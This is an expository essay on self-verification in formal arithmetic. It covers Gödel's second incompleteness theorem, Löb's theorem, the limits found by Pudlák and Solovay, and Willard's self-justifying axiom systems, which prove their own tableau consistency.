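# Trading expressive power for the ability of a system to verify itself

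## What does it mean for a system to verify itself?

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, defeated David Hilbert's plan to secure all of mathematics by proving its consistency within a small, uncontroversial part of arithmetic. But some theories too weak for Gödel's argument do prove their own consistency, and engineers have built proof checkers and compilers that take part in their own verification. Each of these systems either gives something up or proves something weaker than "self-verification" suggests, and we need exact definitions to tell which.

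### Theories and proofs

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a small theory with seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which takes each number to the next. Two of the axioms, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. If we write 1 as S0, then S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = S(S0), which is 2.

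Q lacks induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Q proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and every further case, but without induction it does not prove that 0 + x = x for all x. Adding induction for every property the language can express gives Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

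For weak theories, the choice of proof style matters a good deal. A Hilbert-style proof is a list of sentences in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines, typically by modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. Any line can serve as a lemma for later ones.

A tableau proof is a systematic search for a counterexample. To check the same inference, suppose that A and A → B are true and B is false. If A → B is true, then either A is false or B is true. Both cases contradict the supposition, so no counterexample exists and the inference is valid. The search only breaks up the formulas it started from and never brings in an outside lemma. Hilbert-style and tableau proofs establish the same theorems, but the tableau proof can be so much longer that a weak theory cannot prove that it exists. For such a theory, the claim that no Hilbert-style proof ends in a contradiction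 is stronger than the claim that no tableau proof does.

### Turning proofs into numbers

The sentences of Q and PA are about numbers, so a consistency claim must be translated into a claim about numbers. Gödel did this by giving every symbol a number. In a toy version, let 1 stand for "0", 2 for "S", 3 for "=" and 9 for a line break. Then 0 = 0 becomes 131, S0 = S0 becomes 21321, and a list of those two lines becomes 131921321. If a machine can recognise the axioms of a theory T, it can also check whether a number codes a proof in T by operating on the digits. Arithmetic can describe such operations, so there is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x.

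The consistency statement, Con(T), is then the sentence "for every number p, p does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1". It looks short only because "codes a proof in T" abbreviates a long definition. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, gave the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, and likens the definitions needed just to state the theorem to a computer program many pages long.

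Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, meaning that it attributes to every number some property that a bounded computation can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form, because a finite search settles the matter for any particular even number. A finite calculation can expose a counterexample to a false Π1 sentence, but checking a true one case by case never finishes. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, explains that a consistent theory a little stronger than Q proves by direct calculation, for each particular number n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem concerns Con(T), the single sentence that covers all n at once.

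For the weak theories, it also matters whether a function is total, meaning that the theory proves it has a value for every input. In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, Willard (2013) expresses the totality of multiplication as "for all x and y there is a z such that Mult(x, y, z)", where Mult(x, y, z) is the relation "x times y equals z". A theory can define this relation without proving that multiplication is total. Willard defines Mult using division, and can then write the commutative law as "Mult(x, y, z) if and only if Mult(y, x, z)", which does not imply that any product exists.

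A theory that does not prove multiplication total has no general guarantee that two proofs combine into one longer proof. Proofs are strings coded as numbers. Joining two strings adds their lengths, and adding digits to a number multiplies its size. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) show in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that the code of two joined strings therefore grows like the product of their codes.

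### The derivability conditions

Gödel only outlined a proof of his second theorem. The first detailed one appeared in a 1939 textbook by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and in 1955 the logician Martin Löb reduced what the proof needs to three conditions. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof in T of φ". The conditions are:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
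- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 is easy to show because an actual proof of φ has some code n, and T can confirm by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. D2 is modus ponens for provability. Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. Joining strings this way requires total functions that grow fast enough.

D3 is the hard condition to prove, because proving it amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. For PA, this takes about a dozen pages, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. A much weaker theory than PA is enough, though. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (Kolmakov, 2019) uses elementary arithmetic (EA) as its base theory. EA restricts induction to formulas with bounded quantifiers and has 2^x as a total function, and all three conditions already hold in it. Grobner notes that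 they may fail in Q, D3 in particular.

(A warning for anyone comparing accounts: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* numbers D2 and D3 the other way round. This probably explains a disagreement about Robert Jeroslow, who showed that the second theorem does not need all three. According to the encyclopedia and *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024), Jeroslow did without the modus ponens condition, D2 here. Grobner has Jeroslow doing without D3.)

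### Löb's theorem, and Gödel's as a special case

Löb's theorem answers a natural question: for which sentences φ can a theory prove "if φ is provable, then φ"? One might expect the answer to be "all of them", at least for a theory whose theorems are true. In fact, **if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.**

The proof needs one tool besides D1–D3. The diagonal lemma supplies, for any property of codes that arithmetic can define, a sentence that T proves equivalent to "my code has this property". (The "my" is a figure of speech; the lemma gives an equivalence and nothing more.) Apply it to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ". The result is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is a theorem of T:

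1. L → (□L → φ), one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. L, from 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □L, from 9 by D1.
11. φ, from 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. The assumption enters only at line 7, and from there φ follows in four steps. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes the resemblance to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" seems to establish any φ. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem.

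Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), and since T refutes 0 = 1, that is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. So if T meets the three conditions and proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

A theory can wrongly prove that it is consistent or that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves its own consistency because it proves everything. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem so is the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, yet this theory proves its own inconsistency. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) remarks that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not gain us much, and suggests a more compelling reading of Gödel's result, which is also the one that hurt Hilbert's plan: no theory proves the consistency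 of a stronger one.

A self-verifying theory is a *consistent* theory that proves a natural form of its own consistency statement. Willard's definition of "self-justifying" also requires the theory to be consistent, so someone has to establish its consistency separately, from outside the theory.

The word "natural" rules out definitions of provability that make a consistency proof uninformative. The logician J. Barkley Rosser devised one in which a proof of φ counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code k, so any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k doesn't count, and only finitely many codes up to k remain to be checked. If PA is consistent, Rosser's definition picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. But PA's proof gives no evidence that PA is consistent, because the definition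 would discount a proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k even if one existed.

### Stronger claims than consistency

Consistency is the least that one might want a theory to prove about itself. A reflection principle is the claim that whatever the theory proves is true. In arithmetic it takes the form □φ → φ, and it comes in versions according to which sentences φ it covers. In order of strength, the claims that matter here are:

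- consistency, which is the case where φ is 0 = 1;
- reflection for Π1 sentences, which is □φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ;
- full reflection, which is □φ → φ for every sentence φ.

Full reflection has to be an infinite list of sentences, one for each φ. A single sentence, "everything that T proves is true", would need a definition of truth for arithmetic within arithmetic, and no such definition exists. (There is a still stronger "uniform" version, which covers formulas φ(x) with a claim about all values of x at once.)

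In most theories that logicians study, consistency and Π1 reflection are equivalent. Suppose that T proves a Π1 sentence, "every number has property P", and the sentence is false. Then some number n lacks P, and T can prove this by calculation, so T is inconsistent. The Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are therefore all true, provided that the theory can do the calculations. Even a weak theory can formalise this argument. Łełyk and Nicolai note that S¹₂, whose total functions are exactly those computable in polynomial time, proves the equivalence for a class of sentences much like Π1.

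A weaker theory may prove its own consistency, but if it is consistent, it still cannot prove reflection, □φ → φ, for every Π1 sentence φ. Gödel's first theorem uses a Π1 sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G. Suppose that T also proves □G → G. Then T proves □G → ¬□G, hence ¬□G, hence G. By D1, T also proves □G, so it is inconsistent. This argument needs only D1 and the diagonal lemma, so it also applies to theories too weak to satisfy D2 and D3. Willard finds this limit in his self-justifying systems, which prove their consistency but cannot have reflection for all Π1 sentences.

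Full reflection, the schema □φ → φ for every sentence φ, is stronger still. The theory consisting of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, so its Π1 theorems are all true. But it also proves the false sentence that PA is inconsistent, so consistency does not guarantee that all of a theory's theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, a theory T that satisfies D1–D3 proves □φ → φ exactly when it already proves φ.

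### Three achievements under one name

So far, "self-verification" has meant that a theory proves its own consistency. Programmers and logicians who build software also use it for two other achievements.

In one sense, a system verifies itself by proving that a proof checker for its own logic is faithful. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished formal proof. In a proof assistant, the software with which people write such proofs, the part that does this is called the kernel. A checker is faithful if it accepts only what its stated logic proves. Proving this means showing that whenever the program accepts p as a proof of φ, p is a proof of φ under the definition of Proof(p, x). The logic need not be consistent, nor its theorems true, since a faithful checker for an inconsistent logic would correctly accept a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem therefore does not stop a theory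 T from proving that some checker for T is faithful. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle only for the stronger claim that everything the checker accepts is *true*, which is a reflection principle.

The other concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler is correct if, for every source program, the machine code it produces behaves as the source prescribes. Developers can run a compiler on its own source code, a step known as bootstrapping, and prove that the resulting machine code implements the compiler. This is again a claim about what one program does, not about the consistency of any theory.

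Gödel's theorem directly concerns only consistency. It affects software indirectly, because every proof about a checker or compiler takes place in some theory, and an inconsistent theory would also prove that a broken checker is faithful. The builders must either assume the theory is consistent or justify that belief some other way. How much a self-check adds to their trust in the theory is a separate question.

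### Three meanings of "power"

People often summarize this by saying that a system must trade expressive power for the ability to verify itself. "Expressive power" can mean three things.

Strictly, expressive power is what a language can express. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition without multiplication, has little of it. The theory is consistent, it proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and a mechanical procedure can determine which. But one cannot define "p codes a proof of x" with addition alone, so the theory cannot state its own consistency, let alone prove it. A system with too little expressive power in this sense therefore cannot verify itself.

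A theory's deductive strength is the set of sentences it proves. Q and PA have the same language, so they can state the same things, but only PA proves that 0 + x = x for all x. Gödel's theorem also concerns a gap between what a theory can state and what it can prove, since Con(T) is a sentence in T's own language.

Theories also differ in how fast the functions they prove total can grow. EA proves that 2^x always has a value. Adding an axiom that the superexponential function is total gives the stronger theory that Kolmakov calls EA⁺. The superexponential function produces a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with the height of the tower as an input. The axiom adds no expressive power, because the language of EA can already define the relation between the function's inputs and its output.

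Growth and deductive strength often rise together, as they do from EA to EA⁺, but they need not. Many of Willard's theories prove every Π1 theorem of PA, once the theorems are translated into relations like Mult, and by that measure they are as strong as PA. Yet they do not prove that x + 1 exists for every x, which is what allows them to prove their own Hilbert-style consistency. They give up growth but keep a language that can state a great deal of arithmetic. The builders of a proof checker or a compiler need not give up growth. They can work in a logic far stronger than PA, because the theorem they want to prove is about a program and not about the consistency of the logic.

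## How weak must a theory be before it can prove its own consistency?

Weakening a theory simplifies its consistency statement, which ought to make the statement easier to prove, but it also leaves the theory with less to prove it with. In *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, Franks (2005) asks which effect prevails as one moves down from PA. For most of the way down, the loss of proving power outweighs the simpler statement. Q doesn't prove its own consistency, and neither do many weaker theories. Depending on what is removed, a theory can also lose the ability to state its consistency before it gains the ability to prove it.

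### Presburger arithmetic cannot state the claim

In the late 1920s the logician Alfred Tarski asked his student Mojżesz Presburger whether a theory of addition alone could settle every sentence in its language. According to Haase, in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Presburger found within a couple of months that it could. His method eliminates quantifiers one at a time, replacing "there is an x such that y = x + x", for example, with "2 divides y". This eventually leaves only facts about particular numbers, which a machine can check. Hilbert saw the result as a first step towards completing his programme.

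The same method shows that any set of numbers that a formula of Presburger arithmetic picks out is eventually periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats at a fixed interval, as the even numbers do. No such formula picks out the codes of proofs, because the gaps between them grow without limit. There are infinitely many proofs, and an infinite set that repeats at a fixed interval can't have ever longer gaps. In the toy coding of the previous section, 3 stood for "=", so a number that starts with 33 codes a string that starts with "==", which can't be a proof. That rules out every number from 3,300 to 3,399, from 33,000 to 33,999, and so on.

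Franks jokes that the theory is "too weak even to prove its own consistency". A less obvious case is a somewhat stronger theory that Jacques Herbrand studied in 1931. Herbrand proved it consistent by an argument whose steps the theory can formalise. But the theory has no sentence that expresses its own consistency. The formal derivation can be interpreted as a consistency proof only from outside the theory, so the theory isn't self-verifying.

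### A proof with no first mistake

Q can state Con(Q). The proof of Gödel's theorem in the previous section doesn't settle whether Q can prove Con(Q), because it needs three derivability conditions and Q may not satisfy them all. In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson settled the question by a different method. Visser's *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026) restates their result in its strongest form.

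PA⁻, which extends Q with the ordinary laws of algebra and order but has no induction, does not prove the consistency of the following toy theory. The theory's language has just two sentences, ⊥ (a contradiction) and ⊥ → ⊥. Its only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens. The theory is plainly consistent, since you can't derive ⊥ without already having ⊥.

To show this, Bezboruah and Shepherdson built a non-standard model, a structure that satisfies every axiom of PA⁻ but contains extra, infinitely large numbers. One of these numbers codes an infinitely long "proof". It starts with an endless run of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with a run of ⊥ that has a last line but no first one. Each ⊥ follows from an earlier ⊥ and an earlier ⊥ → ⊥, so every line obeys the rules. Induction would rule out such a sequence, because it implies that if any line is ⊥, there is a first such line. Without induction,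 PA⁻ can't rule it out, and neither can Q, which is contained in PA⁻.

The argument depends on how one codes sequences as numbers, and it does not apply to stronger theories such as EA, where no such object can exist. Pavel Pudlák published a far more general result in *Cuts, consistency statements and interpretations* (1985): **if a consistent theory interprets Q and a computer can list its axioms, the theory does not prove its own Hilbert-style consistency.** A theory interprets Q if one can translate the language of arithmetic into its language so that the axioms of Q become theorems. Set theory, for example, interprets Q by treating numbers as certain sets.

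### Cuts and how to shorten them

The main device in Pudlák's proof is the cut. A formula is a cut in a theory if the theory proves that it holds of 0, and that whenever it holds of x, it also holds of Sx and of every number below x. PA has induction, so it proves that every cut contains all the numbers. In Q a cut can be proper, meaning that Q proves that it contains each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) but doesn't prove that it contains all of them.

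The formula 0 + x = x from the previous section nearly defines a cut. Q proves that 0 has this property, and that if x has it, so does Sx, because 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. One must also require that everything below x has the property, which takes some care in Q. Visser points out in *Bootstrapping on Cuts in Q* that Q doesn't even prove x ≤ Sx. The same note describes a model of Q with three extra elements, each equal to its own successor, in which addition isn't associative. Restricting attention to a suitable cut excludes elements for which such laws fail.

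Shortening a cut means replacing it with a smaller one that has better properties. Pudlák credited the method to Robert Solovay. Suppose that I is a cut in which addition and multiplication obey the usual laws, but that adding two members of I may lead outside it. Define J as the set of all x such that y + x is in I for every y in I. Then:

- J contains 0, because y + 0 = y.
- If J contains x, it contains Sx, because y + Sx = S(y + x) and I is closed under successor.
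- If J contains w and z, it contains w + z. For any y in I, y + w is in I, so (y + w) + z is in I, and by associativity that is y + (w + z).

J is also contained in I, since 0 + x = x. So we have turned a cut closed only under successor into one closed under addition. We can shorten J again to get closure under multiplication, by keeping only the x in J such that y · x is in J for every y in J.

Buss (1998), in *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic*, explains that one can go a step further, to a function written # and pronounced "smash". If m has a bits and n has b bits, then m # n is 2 to the power a · b. A cut closed under # is large enough to satisfy S¹₂, the polynomial-time theory from the previous section. S¹₂ can carry out Gödel's reasoning about proofs in the ordinary way. (The process does not reach exponentiation. Q doesn't interpret EA, so it has no cut closed under 2^x.)

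Pudlák's theorem follows. Suppose a theory T interprets Q and proves Con(T). If no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, then no number in the shortened cut does. So T proves that the numbers in this cut satisfy both S¹₂ and Con(T). The usual proof of Gödel's theorem then works inside the cut and shows that T is inconsistent.

Pudlák showed that a theory gains nothing by trying to prove only that no number within some cut codes a contradiction. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) reports that no consistent extension of Q proves its own Hilbert-style consistency for even one of its cuts.

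### Does Con(Q) mean anything in Q?

The logician Georg Kreisel objected to results of this kind because Q can't prove even the simplest facts about proofs, so in his view the sentence Con(Q) does not express consistency when it occurs in Q. Bezboruah and Shepherdson conceded the point and wrote in their paper that the question was "devoid of any philosophical interest". Franks sides with Kreisel against Pudlák. On this view, finding a stronger theory inside one of Q's cuts doesn't let Q itself express what the stronger theory expresses.

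Visser replies that the sentence is about the natural numbers, and that its meaning needn't change with the axioms we use. When mathematicians ask whether a theorem needs the axiom of choice, nobody answers that the theorem would mean something else without it. This seems right if the question is what Q proves. Anyone who uses Kreisel's objection to dismiss Pudlák's theorem has to be equally suspicious of a weak theory that does prove its own consistency statement. Franks says that theories near the bottom of the scale may formalise proofs of their own consistency, but that the formulas don't count as consistency claims within those theories.

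### Successor alone is enough

Solovay showed that dropping Q's assumption that addition and multiplication are total functions is not enough to let a theory prove its own Hilbert-style consistency. Suppose that a consistent theory treats addition and multiplication only as relations, like Willard's Mult, which obey the usual laws but needn't always supply a value. If the theory also proves that every number has a successor, that 0 is not a successor, and that different numbers have different successors, then it does not prove its own Hilbert-style consistency.

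Solovay communicated this to Willard privately in 1994 and never published a proof, though several logicians have since published close relatives of it.

Shortening explains why so little is enough. J is defined as before, except that y + x must now exist and lie in I. If x is in J, then y + x exists and, because successor is total, has a successor, y + Sx. Hence Sx is also in J. The theory does not assume that sums exist, but it proves that they exist within a cut. Multiplication follows in the same way.

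This argument fails without the totality of successor, because y + x might be the largest number. In *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, Pakhomov (2019) identifies this as the point where Pudlák's technique no longer applies. Some theories that do not prove successor total do prove their own Hilbert-style consistency.

### Doubling and squaring

Giving up successor weakens a theory severely. If consistency is defined in terms of tableau proofs, which use no lemmas, a theory can prove its own consistency while keeping successor and addition and giving up only the totality of multiplication. This is possible because repeated addition makes numbers grow more slowly than repeated multiplication does.

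Doubling 2 ten times gives 2^11, or 2,048, which has 12 bits. Squaring 2 ten times in succession gives 2^1024, which has 1,025 bits. The second number is so much longer because each squaring roughly doubles the number of bits, while each doubling adds only one.

Proofs are strings of symbols, so the code of a proof has at least about as many bits as the proof has symbols. If a tableau proof can build larger numbers only by addition, each step that does so takes at least one symbol and makes the largest number at most one bit longer. The numbers in the proof therefore have roughly no more bits than the proof's own code. If products always exist, the proof can name 2 · 2, then the square of that, and so on. A hundred such steps might take a few thousand symbols, but they produce 2^(2^100), a number with more than 10^30 bits. A short proof can then reach numbers large enough to code itself and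 vastly longer proofs.

Gödel's argument joins proofs into longer ones, and a theory that doesn't prove that multiplication is total has no general guarantee that the longer proof exists.

Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, acknowledges a limitation. With addition and doubling, one can still name any number N by a term about as long as N is in binary. Eleven, for instance, is 1 + Double(1 + Double(Double(1))). But there is no *brief* proof that a number like 2^(2^100) exists. Reaching it from 2 takes 2^100 − 1 doublings, compared with 100 squarings. Willard argues that engineers have no practical need for such proofs.

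Slow growth doesn't exempt a theory from Solovay's theorem, because Hilbert-style proofs, unlike tableau proofs, can use lemmas to turn slow growth into fast growth. A theory with only successor needs 2,046 steps to get from 2 to 2,048. Once it has proved, as a lemma, that some cut is closed under addition, it can get there in ten by doubling. Once it has proved that a smaller cut is closed under multiplication, ten steps of squaring reach 2^1024. Buss presents an extreme case from Solovay's work of 1976. S¹₂ can prove that a tower of exponents made of k 2s with n on top exists, and the size of these proofs grows only polynomially in k and the number of bits in n, even though a tower of five 2s is 2^65,536.

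Removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by a tower of exponents, so EA can't prove that every Hilbert-style proof can be converted into a lemma-free one. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris proved that EA doesn't even prove the Hilbert-style consistency of Q. EA with the superexponential function added does prove it.

### The limit for tableau proofs

Tableau consistency is a weaker claim, so more theories can prove it, but there is still a limit on which theories can. Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski found an early version of this limit for Herbrand proofs, which are close relatives of tableau proofs that begin by replacing the existential quantifiers in the axioms with function symbols. They showed that a theory with induction for bounded formulas and a total function growing about as fast as # doesn't prove its own Herbrand consistency. Willard (2002), in *How to extend the semantic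 tableaux and cut-free versions*, then proved the tableau version of Gödel's theorem for theories almost as weak as Q. As a result, no natural theory whose axioms make multiplication total proves its own tableau consistency.

Willard sorts theories into four types by which operations they make total. M stands for multiplication, A for addition, S for successor, and NS for no successor.

| Type | Operations that always have a value | Own Hilbert-style consistency | Own tableau consistency |
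|---|---|---|---|
| M | x + 1, x + y, x · y | Not provable | Not provable |
| A | x + 1, x + y | Not provable | Provable in some theories |
| S | x + 1 | Not provable | Provable in some theories |
| NS | None of these | Provable in some theories | Provable in some theories |

The negative entries apply to consistent theories in which addition and multiplication obey the usual laws. Willard's examples for tableau proofs are Type A theories. Types S and NS allow even less growth, so the same approach should work for them.

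Being weak isn't enough to make a theory self-verifying. The theory R, which is weaker than Q, consists of an infinite list of elementary facts, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and the statement that the only numbers up to 2 are 0, 1 and 2. Pudlák's method doesn't work on R, but R is contained in PA⁻, so by Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem it doesn't prove its own consistency. The theories that do were designed for the purpose, and most of them have an axiom that asserts their own consistency.

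The limit also depends on whether a theory has the totality of its functions as an axiom or only as a theorem. A Hilbert-style proof can use "every product exists" as a lemma in either case, but in a lemma-free proof only the axioms are available. Willard used this difference to build unusual theories that prove multiplication total without having it as an axiom, and that also prove their own Herbrand consistency, though not their own tableau consistency. A Herbrand proof can be exponentially longer than a tableau proof of the same theorem, so ruling out a Herbrand proof of a contradiction is easier.

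## How do Willard's arithmetics assert their own consistency without contradiction?

The quickest way to make a theory prove its own consistency is to add the claim as an axiom. In an ordinary theory this produces a contradiction. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, spent 25 years building arithmetics that can include such an axiom and remain consistent.

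Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, turns any consistent theory A that extends PA into a theory called IS(A). IS(A) proves all of A's Π1 theorems and also proves that IS(A) itself has no tableau proof of 0 = 1. We follow the construction with PA as A.

### Functions that never grow

The language of IS(PA) has no symbols for addition or multiplication. It has seven other functions, and none of them ever gives a value larger than its largest input:

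- subtraction, where x − y is 0 if y is larger than x;
- division, rounded down, where x ÷ 0 is x;
- predecessor, which is x − 1, or 0 if x is 0;
- the maximum of two numbers;
- logarithm, which gives the number of binary digits in x;
- the y-th root of x, rounded down;
- a count of the 1s among the last j binary digits of x.

Willard's arithmetics express addition and multiplication as relations instead of functions. For example, "x plus y equals z" becomes "z − x = y and z ≥ x". The condition z ≥ x is needed because subtraction stops at 0. Since 3 − 5 = 0, 5 + 0 would equal 3 without it.

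The statement "x times y equals z" can be written using division that rounds down to a whole number. If x or y is 0, then z is 0. Otherwise, z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y. For x = 3 and y = 4, the number 12 meets both conditions, because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The number 13 meets the first, because 13 ÷ 3 also rounds down to 4, but fails the second, because 12 ÷ 3 is not less than 4.

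No function in the language gives an output larger than its largest input, so if we discard all the numbers from some point on, every function is still defined on the rest. True Π1 sentences also stay true. For example, if the commutative law for multiplication has no counterexample anywhere, it has none below a million. But "every number has a successor" is false of the numbers below a million. It isn't a Π1 sentence in this language, because checking it for x means looking beyond x.

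### Four groups of axioms

Willard numbers the groups from zero.

**Group 0** gives every number a name and includes axioms, such as 2n − n = n, that connect the names. The theory therefore has names for a million and a million and one without a general axiom that every number has a successor.

**Group 1** contains the basic rules for the seven functions, which are enough to calculate any particular value. In IS(PA), it also contains an axiom that every sum exists.

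**Group 2** gives IS(PA) the Π1 theorems of PA. For each Π1 sentence Φ, it contains the axiom "for every y, if y codes a proof of Φ in PA, then Φ". If PA proves Φ, some number p codes the proof, and IS(PA) can verify this by calculation and derive Φ. The axioms take this form, rather than simply listing PA's Π1 theorems, because Group 3 requires a bounded test for what counts as an axiom, and recognising a theorem of PA would take an open-ended search for a proof.

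Anyone who accepts the axioms of IS(PA) has already accepted that PA is consistent, because of Group 2. When Φ is 0 = 1, the Group 2 axiom states that if any number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, then 0 = 1. Since IS(PA) proves that 0 ≠ 1, it also proves that PA is consistent. PA itself can't prove this if it is consistent.

**Group 3** is the axiom "I am consistent". It says that there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1 from Groups 0 to 2 *together with this very sentence*. To write it without circularity, let C(g) be the following formula:

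> No number codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1 from Groups 0 to 2 plus the sentence obtained by substituting the number g for the variable in the formula with code g.

The formula C(x) has a code, N, and the Group 3 axiom is C(N). The extra sentence that C(N) describes is obtained by taking the formula with code N and substituting N for its variable, which gives C(N) itself.

The consistency axiom has to be a Π1 sentence in the restricted language, so Willard has to express "codes a tableau proof" using only functions whose output never exceeds their largest input. He does this with twenty-five conditions, starting with "this string is a term" and ending with "this tree is a tableau proof from these axioms".

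### Why the axiom usually destroys a theory

The logician Stephen Kleene described in 1938 how to write axioms of roughly this kind. Suppose we add to PA an axiom stating that the resulting system, PA\*, is consistent. PA\* then proves its own consistency in one line by citing the axiom. Since PA\* contains PA, it also meets the three derivability conditions. By Gödel's second theorem, PA\* is therefore inconsistent, and the new axiom is false.

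Adding Con(PA) to PA yields a theory that proves PA is consistent but has no axiom about its own consistency. The contradiction arises when the added axiom asserts the consistency of PA "together with this very sentence".

According to Willard, this is why Kleene and later logicians doubted that such axioms had much use.

### Why it does no harm here

The easiest of Willard's consistency proofs concerns ISREF(A), a theory for Hilbert-style proofs that also appears in the 2001 paper. ISREF(A) drops the axiom that every sum exists, and it doesn't prove that every number has a successor either. In place of a single consistency axiom, its Group 3 has one axiom for each sentence Ψ:

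> If p codes a Hilbert-style proof of Ψ in ISREF(A), and every constant in the proof is below x, then Ψ is true of the numbers below x.

"True of the numbers below x" means true when the quantifiers in Ψ range only over 0, 1, ..., x − 1. The sentence 0 = 1 has no quantifiers, so this restriction doesn't affect it. The constants in a proof are always much smaller than the proof's code, so we can also take x to be p. The axiom then implies that if p codes a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, no p codes such a proof, so ISREF(A) proves its own Hilbert-style consistency.

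Now suppose that one of the Group 3 axioms is false.

1. Then there is a false case: a number x and a proof p, with constants below x, of some sentence Ψ that is false of the numbers below x. Among all the false cases, choose one with the smallest x.
2. The rules of proof never lead from true sentences to a false one, whether we are talking about all numbers or only those below x. So p uses some axiom that is false of the numbers below x.
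3. This axiom isn't from Groups 0 to 2. Those are true Π1 sentences, and they stay true when we throw away the larger numbers.
4. So it is a Group 3 axiom. If it is false of the numbers below x, then it has a false case among those numbers, with some x′ smaller than x. This is a genuine false case, because checking a proof never requires numbers larger than the proof's code.
5. But x was the smallest, which is a contradiction.

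All the axioms of ISREF(A) are therefore true, and a theory whose axioms are all true is consistent.

Step 3 depends on the theory having no axiom that says every number has a successor. Such an axiom would be false of the numbers below x, so it could be the false axiom in p, and the argument would stop there. No other argument would work either, because by Solovay's theorem adding this axiom would make the theory inconsistent.

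The same method doesn't work for IS(PA), because its axiom that every sum exists is also false of the numbers below x. Willard uses the slow growth of tableau proofs instead. Suppose that IS(PA) is inconsistent, and let y be the smallest number that codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1. The proof is a tree that starts from 0 ≠ 1, and every branch contains a sentence and its negation.

We can follow a branch down from the top, giving each unknown number a suitable value when the tree introduces it and taking a true side at every fork. If every sentence on the branch is true, the branch can't contain both a sentence and its negation, which contradicts the supposition that the tree is a proof.

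The only doubtful sentence is the Group 3 axiom, which states that no number codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1. Since y is the smallest counterexample, the axiom is true of all the numbers below y. It can yield a false instance only if the branch reaches y or a larger number.

Every number on the branch is less than y. The constants in the proof are all below √y, and larger numbers enter only through the axiom that sums exist. Each use of that axiom at most doubles the largest number so far. A proof with code y has about log₂ y bits, so it can use the axiom fewer than ⅓ log₂ y times. Every number on the branch is therefore below √y · y^(1/3), or y^(5/6).

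If products always existed, repeated squaring would let the branch pass y in a short proof.

Both arguments are made outside the theories they are about, and both assume that A's Π1 theorems are true. If PA is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, so IS(PA) is consistent too. Willard describes the consistency of IS(PA) as just as certain as PA's, and the argument gives no reason to think it more certain.

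### These theories can diagonalize

The Group 3 axiom in Willard's theories is a sentence that refers to itself. The theories therefore can't be too weak for diagonalization, the construction of such sentences, although people often explain Willard's results that way.

Willard constructed the sentence from outside, but the theories themselves can prove the equivalence that makes such sentences useful. Willard shows that they prove G ↔ ¬□G, where G is the sentence from Gödel's first theorem. The only hard step is proving that substituting a certain number into a certain formula has exactly one result. This is a Π1 theorem of PA, so Group 2 supplies it.

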